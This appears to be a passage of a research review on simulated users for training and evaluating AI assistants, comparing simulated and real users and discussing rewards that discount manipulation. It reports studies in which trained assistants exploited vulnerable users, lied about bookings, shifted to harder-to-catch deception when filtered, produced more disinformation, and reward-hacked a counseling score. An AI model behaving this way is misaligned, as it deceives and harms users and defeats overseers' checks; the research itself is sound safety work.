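| Recommender | Counterfactual rating: true | Counterfactual rating: estimated | Sum of three ratings: true | Sum of three ratings: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on the programmed users | −1.09 | 2.05 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| No penalty, trained on the learned model | −1.83 | 1.48 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalty, trained on the programmed users | 4.57 | 3.88 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
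| Penalty, trained on the learned model | 4.43 | 4.41 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The estimates correctly rank the penalized recommenders above the others in every column. But the counterfactual rating is off by more than 3 points for the two manipulative recommenders and by less than 1 for the two penalized ones. The learned model gives the manipulative ones a positive rating when the true rating is negative. Larger errors on manipulative recommenders are a problem for a safety check, and they may occur because manipulation pushes users into states that the logs rarely cover. The learned model also scores the penalized recommender trained against it slightly higher than the one trained on the programmed users, although the latter is actually better.

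With real people, nobody could compile the "true" columns. Logs record choices, not preferences, and the network's estimates of preferences depend on the choice rule its designers assumed. Carroll and colleagues suggest that correct predictions of behavior can give some confidence in the model. In their tests, a worse choice rule did lead to worse predictions of choices, so designers could use prediction error to reject bad rules. But two rules may predict the same choices while implying different preferences, and designers then can't tell from the logs which rule is right.

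Designers commonly have a model read each finished conversation in the logs and attach a label such as "frustrated", then train the simulator to write the user's messages given that label. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Controllable User Simulation* that this biases the simulator, because the label partly reflects what the logged assistant did.

In their example, customers buy one item 80% of the time and another 20%, and the logged assistant recommended each equally often. A simulator that starts from a label for whether the customer bought something learns a success rate of 50%. It still predicts 50% for a new assistant that always recommends the better item, though the true rate is 80%. Similarly, a simulated supplement customer labeled "worried" might stay worried with the plain-spoken default assistant, even though the alarming one caused the worry in the logs. Tennenholtz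 and colleagues recommend using only traits that were fixed before the conversation, or a state that the simulator updates at each turn from the history so far, as Carroll and colleagues' network does.

### Language models trained on simulated approval

In 2024, Williams and colleagues replaced the equations with a language model. Their assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model even then, and in most environments the same model also played the user. The simulated user read the conversation and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the assistant on both, then repeated the process with new conversations. Current models are far more capable, so the pattern of results matters more than the exact rates.

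In the therapy chats where 2% of users were vulnerable, background notes described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Further runs, with half the users vulnerable, showed that the assistant didn't need such an obvious hint. It learned to exploit vulnerable users even faster when the only difference was that they liked red and the others liked blue. In another version, both groups began with identical messages and notes, so the assistant could tell them apart only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

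A simulator that supplies a reward therefore has to be accurate for each kind of user, as well as on average. If it wrongly gives a high rating to bad advice for one kind of user in fifty, its average ratings may look excellent, but training can still teach the assistant to give that advice to real users of that kind.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They first mixed in standard safety training examples, which made up as much as 75% of the data. This barely reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy chats, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which could give developers false confidence. They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but in the booking environment the assistant switched from lying about the booking to talking users out of the trip, which the filter was worse at catching. The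 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar risk, that training models to be truthful can inadvertently reward deception that is harder to detect.

The experiments didn't test a path-specific reward, which would probably work in one of these environments and fail in the other. In the booking environment, the user approves because the assistant has convinced them that the booking went through. If that belief counts as delicate and the default assistant is honest, the counterfactual user knows the booking failed and would be unlikely to approve of the assistant's false confirmation.

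In the therapy chats, vulnerable users already want permission for a bad habit when they arrive, and they send one message and rate one reply. A conversation with the default assistant might leave them wanting that permission just as much, in which case the counterfactual user would also approve of the harmful reply. Here the assistant gets better ratings by finding users who already reward bad advice, not by changing what users want.

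### When the simulator supplies the reward

When an assistant trains on a simulator's ratings, every choice in the simulator's design becomes part of the objective. *RLVER* (2025), which uses a simulated user's emotional state as the reward, compares two versions of that user. The first may respond well to general encouragement even if the assistant doesn't address its problem. The second responds well only when the assistant deals with what it came for, and it reveals less about what that is. Both could pass for real people, but an assistant trained on the first can earn reward with encouragement alone.

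El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open models of about 8 billion parameters to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 personas, who chose between pairs of messages, and the two models were trained on the winning messages. Another model then checked for harmful content such as misrepresentation and disinformation. Harmful content became more frequent in 18 of 20 comparisons across models, training methods and types of harm. The largest relative rise was in one model's disinformation on social media, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, while the other model's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

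El and Zou also showed real people product descriptions from one of the models before and after training. The participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices (56%), so persuasion learned from a simulated audience can carry over to people. But misrepresentation in that model's sales pitches had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%, too little to explain most of the gain, so the experiment doesn't show that the dishonest part of what it learned also carries over.

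A more recent design resembles the fixed-state baseline. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, trained a simulator on logs from a short-video platform, then froze it. A recommender proposes several items for the same user history, and the simulator predicts the rating each would get. Because no item can affect the history used to judge it, the comparison is fairer than one between items a real user saw in sequence.

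With this reward, a recommender with 1.7 billion parameters matched or beat much larger models at picking the items users preferred. But Li and colleagues use the user's actual history, including any influence from earlier recommendations. They hold the user's state constant across candidates and don't estimate what it would have been under a default recommender.

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model with a path-specific reward over its user's state. Two related methods remove part of the incentive to manipulate the user, without estimating how an unmanipulated user would have reacted. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent on the immediate reward for each step plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. An assistant trained this way gains nothing from frightening a user now to win approval several turns later, unless the overseer's estimate favors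 the frightening message. It can still gain from a single message that both frightens the user and sells them something. *RLHS*, which has evaluators judge advice after seeing a simulated outcome, produced better results for users than training on immediate feedback, in simulation and in experiments with people.

The most closely related work, *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026), applies the path-specific idea to the model's own answers. It studies models that give in to a user's pressure, using a test in which the user's disagreement is sometimes real evidence, because the user is a reliable witness, and sometimes only pressure. Under pressure alone, a 7-billion-parameter model changed its answer 77% of the time.

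The remedy runs the model again on the same prompt with the pressure removed and the evidence kept, then copies part of the model's internal activity from that second run into the first. In 300 test cases, the model resisted all the pressure and accepted all the evidence. A version that needs only one run resisted pressure 73% of the time and accepted evidence 97% of the time.

This method changes how a trained model answers, without reward or further training. Someone must write a version of the prompt without the pressure, which is easy when the pressure and the evidence are in separate sentences. Yang and Yeung expect the method to work less well when one sentence contains both, such as a true but frightening warning.

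## Simulated and real users compared on ordinary tasks

Most researchers who compare real users with language models that simulate them have measured level fidelity, which is how closely the simulator matches the average rates seen with real users, such as how often they complain or how often the assistant solves their problem. A path-specific reward mainly needs effect fidelity, which means that when the assistant's behavior changes, the simulator's reaction changes as a real user's would. Level fidelity is easier to check because it requires only ordinary conversations.

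### Three ways to build a simulator

The simplest simulator is an assistant model with a prompt. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tell the model to play a human user with a given goal and not to be too detailed. A persona prompt also describes the user, for example as impatient.

In *What does it take to build a human-like user simulator?*, Lin and Tomlin (2025) point out that much of what a simulator should know about a person, such as their beliefs and preferences, is hard to get from people. Two students who both say they know a mathematical method may understand it very differently, and a model told only that "the user knows this method" may simulate the average person who says so. A persona such as "a customer worried about her health" doesn't specify how worried she is or what would calm her.

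The third approach is to train a model on real users' messages. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) introduces UserLM-8B, a model trained to write the user's side of a conversation instead of the assistant's. The researchers started from an 8-billion-parameter model with no assistant training and trained it on about 344,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. The model learns to predict each user message from the conversation so far and a short summary of the user's goal, and to output an end marker where the real user stopped. The summary is deliberately vague because a model that gets every detail repeats them.

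Logs rarely show what users thought of a reply, which makes it hard to derive a reward from them. The simulator in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* writes a private thought and a rating from 1 to 5 before each message. Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the thoughts and ratings in the training data from WildChat transcripts, so the simulator imitates real users' words but another model's guesses about their satisfaction. On 909 conversations that people had rated themselves, its ratings correlated only modestly with theirs (0.38 to 0.40, depending on model size), though more strongly than those of prompted models of the same sizes (0.24 to 0.34).

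### Writing like a user

Naous and colleagues compared UserLM-8B with prompted assistant models on six tests of human-likeness.

| Test | Prompted GPT-4o | UserLM-8B | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in opening messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Word overlap with the summary of the goal | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending where the real user did (F1 score out of 100) | 1 | 64 | – |
| Likelihood of human authorship, according to an AI-text detector | 3% | 80% | 90% |
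| Staying in the user's role | 39% | 94% | Not measured |
| Keeping to the goal when the assistant suggests another | 71% | 95% | Not measured |

In the role test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, usually tried to answer instead of staying in its role. It did better than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three of the six tests and worse on the other three. Naous and colleagues argue that training a model to be a good assistant makes it a worse simulated user, because assistants are complete, orderly and accommodating.

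Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o solve 65 math and programming tasks for different simulated users. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. They conclude that the more realistic user gives a better estimate of how the assistant would do with people. But no real users did these tasks with the assistant, and UserLM-8B revealed only about 76% of the necessary information, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. Real users leave things out too, but a simulator can also lower the score by imitating them badly.

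### The same tasks with people

τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, normally has a language model play the customer. The agent changes orders or bookings in a database, and a program checks the result. Two groups of researchers have put people in the customer's place.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first had GPT-4o play both agent and customer, five times for each retail task. They sorted the tasks into six levels by number of successes, from zero to five, and picked three from each level. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each played the customer in four tasks with the same agent.

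The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants. Its average with the simulated customer was 50%, because the success levels are evenly spaced from 0% to 100%. The averages differ by only about five points, but the typical gap within levels was 15.1 points, which Seshadri and colleagues call the calibration error. The simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks, where the agent always failed with the simulated customer but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. It overestimated success on moderate tasks, where the agent succeeded three times out of five with the simulated customer but only 39.0% of the time with people.

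The way the tasks were chosen may explain part of the first error. When the agent fails a task five times in a row, some of that is probably bad luck, and it would do better on a rerun even with the same simulated customer. The second error is harder to explain this way. The agent's average over all retail tasks with this simulator was about 68%, so on a rerun of the 60% tasks, its success rate would be more likely to rise than to fall to 39%.

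The error also varied between groups of people. In the US, it was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group.

Conversations with simulated and real users may fail for different reasons even when their success rates match. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with people. People more often caused the failure themselves, for example by misunderstanding the task or following only part of the instructions.

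*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 retail and airline tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose models made the agent look better than people did. These models volunteered information early, stayed polite and rarely got angry. 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's.

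Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the conversations that people had rated. Its ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the rating scale for how human-like the agent seemed and by 18% for overall quality, but slightly lower for whether the agent had completed the task. Like the simulated customer who overrates long answers, a rater that overrates one quality this much could train the assistant to favor it over others that people care about more.

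### When personas and training help

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini a less agreeable simulator by giving it a persona based on the differences they had found between simulated and real users. On 50 tasks, some behaviors moved closer to people's, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when seven simulators attempted the tasks from 1,000 real chatbot conversations covering 16 subjects. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told only to be a human user, and 2,102 when given a persona tailored to the task. For all three models the researchers prompted, the tailored persona also made the pattern of personal disclosures less realistic, probably because the models kept mentioning the details they had been given. The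 simulated users sounded happier than real ones and praised the chatbot more.

UserLM-8B was the closest to real users overall in this comparison, although it wrote too little (90 words) and was worse than some prompted models at judging when to stop. But in Zhou and colleagues' tests it scored only 62.0 for similarity to people, while the best prompted model scored 76.0 and separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

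The two results probably differ because of the tasks. Many of Liu and colleagues' conversations came from WildChat, which UserLM-8B was trained on. τ-bench requires the simulator to follow detailed instructions about an order or a flight, and UserLM-8B sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. The agent did worse with UserLM-8B than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulator's trouble following instructions. The same trouble may have contributed to GPT-4o's fall to 57.4%. Developers who want to use a trained simulator in a supplement shop would need to test it on that shop's conversations.

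### Customers who never walk away

In most of these comparisons, the researchers gave people a goal. Someone told to return a pair of shoes won't decide halfway through that it isn't worth the trouble. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents seeking a partner for their adult child. Of these customers, 793 went on to pay.

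Chen gave the simulator a real conversation up to a certain point and had it write the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The customer was classified as considering the purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. Where a real customer wrote that they were busy, the simulated one asked about the price.

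Telling the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or unresponsive nearly removed the average error. But the simulated messages still sounded slightly too keen for customers who didn't buy, and now sounded too reluctant for those who did. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

That conclusion seems too strong, because a perfect simulator would show the same pattern. Suppose two customers have identical conversations up to some point, and then one leaves while the other asks the price and buys. Nothing in the shared conversation distinguishes the two customers, so a simulator given only that text can at best produce both replies in the right proportion. If researchers then sort the conversations by who bought, the simulator's replies will look too keen compared with the customer who left and too reluctant compared with the one who bought.

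Chen's comparison by sales tactic avoids this problem because it doesn't sort customers by what they did later. After a sales pitch, 45% of real customers' messages and 75% of simulated customers' messages showed them considering the purchase. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. An assistant trained on these simulated reactions would overestimate how well pitches work, which is a problem for anyone trying to discourage manipulation. But the sales agent chose when to pitch, so we can't tell from the data how much a pitch changed a given customer's mind.

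### Training an assistant against a simulator

Suh and colleagues judged simulated users by the assistants trained with them. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, each in conversation with a different simulated user built on the same 14-billion-parameter model. Two other models scored each conversation to provide the reward, so only the simulated user differed between runs.

In the final test, 283 people worked on a piece of writing, such as a blog post, with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with a role-playing model won 51% of comparisons against the untrained original, indistinguishable from a tie. The assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat won 58% against the original and 57% against the role-play-trained assistant.

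The role-play-trained assistant had apparently adapted to its training partner. It scored 88.5 out of 100 with that partner but 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator. The other assistant scored 88.7 and 82.5, respectively. On an automated benchmark, personas improved the results of role-play training but didn't close the gap. Larger fine-tuned simulators produced better assistants, while larger role-playing models made no clear difference.

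These results show that a better simulator can raise real people's approval, at least for writing help from small models. But a manipulative assistant also raises approval, so a win rate can't show whether the people who chose had been manipulated.

A conversation partner also does not protect the training from a faulty reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counseling assistant on a reward model, which had learned to predict which replies psychologists would prefer. They observed reward hacking, in which an assistant raises its score without improving its work. The assistant's score from the reward model kept rising, while its performance on a separate counseling benchmark improved and then fell. In one run, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

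This first experiment rewarded single replies. Baldo and colleagues thought longer conversations might help because the reward model could penalize the assistant for repeating itself. They had another model play the patient, so that the assistant wrote up to four replies per conversation. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Retraining the reward model on about 15,000 examples of the bad habits didn't prevent this either, since the assistant developed mostly different ones. Using a model to detect and penalize new bad habits as they appeared during training did help.

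In that experiment, the reward model, not the simulated patient, produced the exploitable score. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* comes closer to using a simulator as the estimated user, because the assistant trains on the simulator's own ratings. A small assistant trained this way met 41.4% of the requirements in a benchmark of user requests, up from 28.8% before training. Using a separate judge gave almost the same result, 41.1%, but took more than twice as much computation. Another model graded the benchmark, so these scores don't show whether people would have been more satisfied.

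### Why researchers use simulators anyway

Proponents compare simulators with the practical alternatives. *KnowSim* (2026) notes that users with a fixed script can't react to what the assistant says, and that there are too few live participants to test many combinations of assistant and user. Suh and colleagues add that simulation is cheap and doesn't expose people to a half-trained model. Avoiding that exposure matters especially in research on manipulation, because it would be wrong to frighten thousands of customers to learn how fear changes their ratings.

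Simulated conversations are also easy to repeat. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check the ranking. Simulators trained on real messages have room to improve, since the 8-billion-parameter UserLM beat a 1-billion-parameter version on all six of Naous and colleagues' tests.

But more logs may not help with manipulation, because they probably contain little of it and each user saw only one version of the conversation. Lin and Tomlin consider it an open question whether simulators can predict how a student's answers change after an explanation, and that change should be easier to measure than a change in trust or fear.

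A simulator can match real users' average approval and still give the wrong reward. Suppose the supplement shop's assistant has used the plain and alarming openings equally often, and followed each with the pitch half the time and the summary the other half. By the earlier figures, customers approved of 65% of the pitches and 55% of the summaries. A simulator that ignores the opening could reproduce both rates. Training on its approval would favor the pitch, but customers who had seen only the plain opening approve of the summary more often, 58% of the time versus 50% for the pitch. To find the error, researchers would have to vary the opening and compare how much approval changes among real and simulated customers.

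## Whether simulated users respond to influence as people do

No published study appears to have compared how much a frightening opening changes the reactions of real and simulated people. The closest studies make this comparison for simpler changes, such as whether the assistant disagrees with the user, what argument it makes or how certain it sounds.

This change matters more than the average reaction, because designers can use a simulator to correct real ratings. In the supplement shop, 80% of customers approve of the pitch after the alarming opening. Designers could have the simulator rate the pitch twice, once as customers who heard the alarming opening and are mostly worried, and once as customers who heard the plain opening and are mostly calm. They would then subtract the difference from the real 80%. If the simulated ratings are 90% and 60%, each ten points too high, the difference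 is still 30 points, which gives the correct score of 50%.

Errors in the simulated difference carry over into the corrected score. If the simulator finds a difference of only 10 points, the corrected score is 70%, well above the honest summary's 58%, so the assistant still scores higher by scaring people. Underestimating influence therefore hides manipulation. A simulator can also overestimate influence and penalize harmless replies. For example, if real customers calmly approve of a plain note about side effects but the simulated customer panics and approves out of fear, designers would subtract approval that the note earned by being useful.

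### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether simulators with more realistic answers also predict effects better, using an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Most participants received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, and the rest received none. All then reported their beliefs and their support for climate policies, and could do a tedious task to have trees planted. Li and Ji gave three small language models each participant's profile and the text of any message, and had them predict the results.

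The models' predictions for individuals were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, about as accurate as simple regressions fitted to human data (23 to 24 points). But the models' estimates of how much each message changed people's answers were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error.

Li and Ji then chose prompts as a company might, by checking predictions against people who had received no message. The prompt that produced the most realistic answers showed the model how six similar participants had answered, but it made the estimated effects less accurate in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error on tree planting rose from 8 to 44 points. Another prompt had the model reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their behavior. It made the estimated effects more accurate in 8 of 9 combinations, but its answers weren't consistently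 more realistic.

Part of the trouble was that the models inferred behavior from attitudes. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with planting trees (0.11). Among participants simulated by GPT-4o-mini with the basic prompt, the correlation was 0.39. A simulation of a worried customer could go wrong in the same way, approving of a sales pitch because approval seems typical of worried people. Larger models may do better, but their developers would have to measure effects to find out.

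### When the assistant disagrees

Huang compared users' real next messages with ones a simulator wrote, using ordinary chats from WildChat in which the user had stated a position and the assistant had explicitly challenged or endorsed it. The main simulator was GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model. A judge model, GPT-6.1 Sol, labeled each message with its source hidden. A message counted as pushback if it expressed doubt about, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said, or if it insisted on the user's position.

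In the 1,777 conversations with both a real and a simulated reply, real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The simulator Luna pushed back after 27.1% of both. Huang defines the stance gap as the simulator's increase in pushback rate from endorsement to challenge, minus real users' increase. Luna's stance gap is −12 points, with a 95% interval from −17 to −8. A simulator whose pushback rate was too high by the same number of points after challenges and endorsements would have a stance gap of zero.

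Luna did, though, write that the assistant had misread the request ("I meant ...") after 21.2% of challenges, compared with 3.5% of endorsements. Real users did so after 5.7% of challenges and 2.8% of endorsements. Claude read 40 of Luna's messages of this kind for Huang and found that about half just insisted on the request in other words. If 30% to 50% of all such messages are pushback, the stance gap shrinks to between −8 and −5 points, and if all of them are, it disappears. The size of Luna's failure therefore depends a good deal on which of these messages count as disagreement rather than misunderstanding.

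The reasons for pushing back differ more clearly. A judge model also decided whether the assistant's position was correct.

| Assistant's reply | Assistant's position, according to the judge | Pushback from real users | Pushback from Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge | Incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement | Correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsement | Incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

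When Luna played real users, it reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right, whereas the users themselves had reacted mainly to whether the assistant agreed with them. When the assistant endorsed a mistaken claim, Luna often argued against the position it was supposed to hold. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees an object cross the horizon. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it fails.

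Huang suggests that this may be a curse of knowledge, in which people who know something struggle to imagine not knowing it. This would be a serious flaw for the supplement shop. If the alarming message frightens customers because they don't know how rare deficiencies are, a simulator with that information may respond calmly, and designers would conclude that the message has little effect.

Luna might still be useful for training. An assistant that tried to avoid Luna's pushback would gain little by agreeing with users' mistakes, so training with Luna may be healthier than training on real users' reactions. But the score would then measure how well the assistant satisfies a fact-checker, and it would be only as reliable as Luna's knowledge.

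Other simulators came closer to the real effect, although Huang ran the Claude models on only 200 conversations.

| Simulator | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Stance gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | −12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | −4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | +5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +8 |

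Sonnet and Opus pushed back far too often, so Luna would look better in a comparison of averages. But they came closer than Luna to responding to the assistant's stance as real users did.

Huang also tried to make Luna respond more like real users. Showing it how three real users had replied in similar conversations lowered its pushback rate to about 24%, but the rate was still nearly the same after challenges and endorsements. A different prompt told Luna to use only the knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. Luna's pushback rate was then 12 percentage points higher after challenges than after endorsements, close to the 10-point difference for real users in that sample.

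Almost all of this improvement came from Luna correcting the user's own claims less often. It still disputed 52% of the challenges the judge considered wrong, down from 54%. If excess knowledge were the whole problem, this rate should have fallen more. The prompt also named the behavior Huang was measuring, so Luna may simply have followed the instruction.

The study is observational. Assistants challenged some users and endorsed others for reasons related to what they wrote, and Huang used different search procedures to find the two kinds of reply. In the largest batch from a single procedure, the stance gap was −8 points, barely distinguishable from zero. When one alternative judge rated a sample of 100 conversations, the gap was close to zero.

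A simulator could also close the gap with real users for the wrong reason. If assistants mostly challenge argumentative people, the simulator could infer from a challenge that the user is argumentative and push back more, even if being challenged had no effect on anyone.

Some measurements hardly depend on the simulator. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of sycophancy in longer conversations, replaced its simulated user with other models. Each assistant's rate of sycophancy varied by no more than seven points, although failures on the benchmark's other main measure rose steeply with stronger simulators. The stable sycophancy rates are reassuring for comparing assistants, but the simulators may all differ from people in the same way.

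### Persuasion by a single message

Models do seem to share mistakes. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026), eight models agreed with each other considerably more than with people about which arguments are persuasive. The data come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark the replies that change their mind. Chen and colleagues paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Each model played the original poster and decided whether a reply changed its view.

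Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models misjudged 41% to 46% of the replies, compared with about half for random guessing.

Some of this error is unavoidable. The models knew nothing about the person beyond the post, and a real person may overlook a good reply or concede only after more discussion. Such accidents are less likely to explain why people and models responded to different features of the replies:

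- **Novelty.** People were more often persuaded by replies whose vocabulary differed from their own post, and models by replies that stayed close to it.
- **Confidence.** Assertive wording helped to persuade people but made no clear difference to the models.
- **Emotion.** Purely emotional replies persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24%, although only 1% of the replies were of this kind.
- **Credibility.** When a reply combined an appeal to experience or authority with other appeals, it tended to persuade models more often than people.

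A simulator that underrates emotional appeals would miss much of what an alarming opening does to customers.

The models also erred in different directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 75% of the replies that had failed to persuade the real person, while GLM-4.7 rejected about 62% of those that had succeeded. All eight models became more resistant when prompted to predict the person's reaction as outside observers instead of playing the person. This reversed Gemini's error, so that it accepted only 17% of the failed replies but rejected 76% of the successful ones. Depending on the prompt, using the same model could therefore penalize harmless replies or miss manipulation.

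A controlled experiment produced somewhat better results, at least on average. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in the UK rated their opinion on three topics, such as a universal basic income, on a five-point scale, then read three Reddit comments on each topic and rated their opinion again. Six models predicted the second rating from each person's profile, first rating and the comments they had read.

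Five of the six models showed no significant lean in either direction. But the average error for an individual was between 0.64 and 0.90 points, and errors on some topics and sets of comments offset errors on others. The models also changed their opinion more often than people did, but usually by a smaller amount. Using them to correct real ratings would therefore overestimate the influence of harmless replies that leave real people's opinions unchanged, and underestimate the influence of replies that change them a lot.

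The predictions became unreliable when the models had to guess the first rating, and adding demographic and personality details didn't consistently help. Pohl and colleagues warn that in longer simulations, beliefs may drift away from realistic values even if they start out accurate. Such drift would be a problem for designers who want to simulate many turns with the default assistant to find out what state it leaves the user in.

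Simulated users seem to give in to other people's opinions as well as to their arguments. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, simulated 341 people who had rated political statements, seen other participants' ratings and then had a chance to revise their own. For 11 of 12 models, the revisions followed the other ratings more closely than real people's did, and the difference was statistically significant for eight. The models also had to produce the first ratings themselves, so errors in those ratings may account for some of the difference.

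### Influence over a whole conversation

Manipulation by a chat assistant is more likely to develop over several messages. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, recruited 1,035 people in the US and UK, who each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. They rated a related belief from 0 to 100, discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and rated the belief again. Participants were randomly assigned to one of six conditions:

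| GPT-4o's hidden aim | With the participant's profile | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with manipulative tactics | Condition A | Condition B |
| Well-meaning, with manipulative tactics | Condition C | Condition D |
| None | Condition E | Condition F |

Beliefs moved by about 16 points on average, counting moves in either direction, although the median change was close to zero. Four models then predicted the second rating from each conversation and the first rating. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, so the conversations contain information about who changed their mind.

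The models' predictions were off by 14 to 17 points on average. Beliefs moved by about 16 points, so predicting no change for everyone would have done about as well. GPT-4o did slightly better than that baseline, and Llama-3.1-70B did slightly worse. GPT-4o also tended to predict too little change, which would hide manipulation, while Llama and Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted too much, but these biases were only one to three points.

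Openly manipulative conversations may be easier to predict. GPT-4o's correlation was highest, at 0.54, when the assistant had the participant's profile and a harmful aim. The four models' correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.34 when the assistant had the profile and a well-meaning aim.

All four models could read what the participant wrote, and a message such as "I hadn't thought of that" is a strong hint. A simulator lacks this advantage because it must write those messages itself. Designers who estimate the user's state from the real messages fail the independence test.

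Looking for manipulative language cannot replace estimating the user's state. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o score the conversations with methods from four earlier studies of manipulation and persuasion. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how far beliefs moved, and only weakly (0.14).

### A simulator with explicit beliefs

Most simulators leave the user's beliefs implicit in the text. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, built one that stores them as numbers. They compared it with data from 255 people who talked with GPT-5, which usually argued against the person's initial view of a claim. Participants rated their agreement with the claim after each GPT-5 message. In the main comparison of 171 people, both written and spoken persuasion changed beliefs more than a conversation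 on an unrelated topic did. In a smaller analysis, about half the participants barely changed their views, while the others changed a lot early on and then drifted partway back.

The simulated person is a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs connected by probabilities. Agreement that social media make people stupid, for example, may depend partly on the belief that short videos reduce attention spans. The person starts with a low, medium or high level of agreement and is susceptible to logic, emotion or authority. Each turn then has three steps:

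1. A language model splits the persuader's message into separate arguments. For each argument, it records which beliefs are at stake, which way the argument pushes, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. A fixed formula raises or lowers the probability of those beliefs. The change is larger if the argument is more relevant and its style suits the simulated person.
3. A language model writes the person's reply, based on the updated beliefs and the conversation so far.

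This design suits a path-specific reward. Designers could run the default assistant, save the beliefs it produces in the simulated person, and hold them fixed while that person reacts to the actual assistant's reply. A model that only has a prompt offers no numerical beliefs to hold fixed. Designers would still need to work out how beliefs affect approval, because the network doesn't rate replies.

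The results look good on some tests and inconclusive on others.

| Test | Belief network | Ordinary prompted model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| How human the conversation seems to a judge model, out of 100 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 80.0 |
| Error in reproducing a particular person's beliefs | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.151 |
| Extra movement when the persuader only repeats the claim | −0.07 | +0.08 | Not measured |
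| Difference between arguing for and against the same claim | 0.08 | 0.15 | Not measured |

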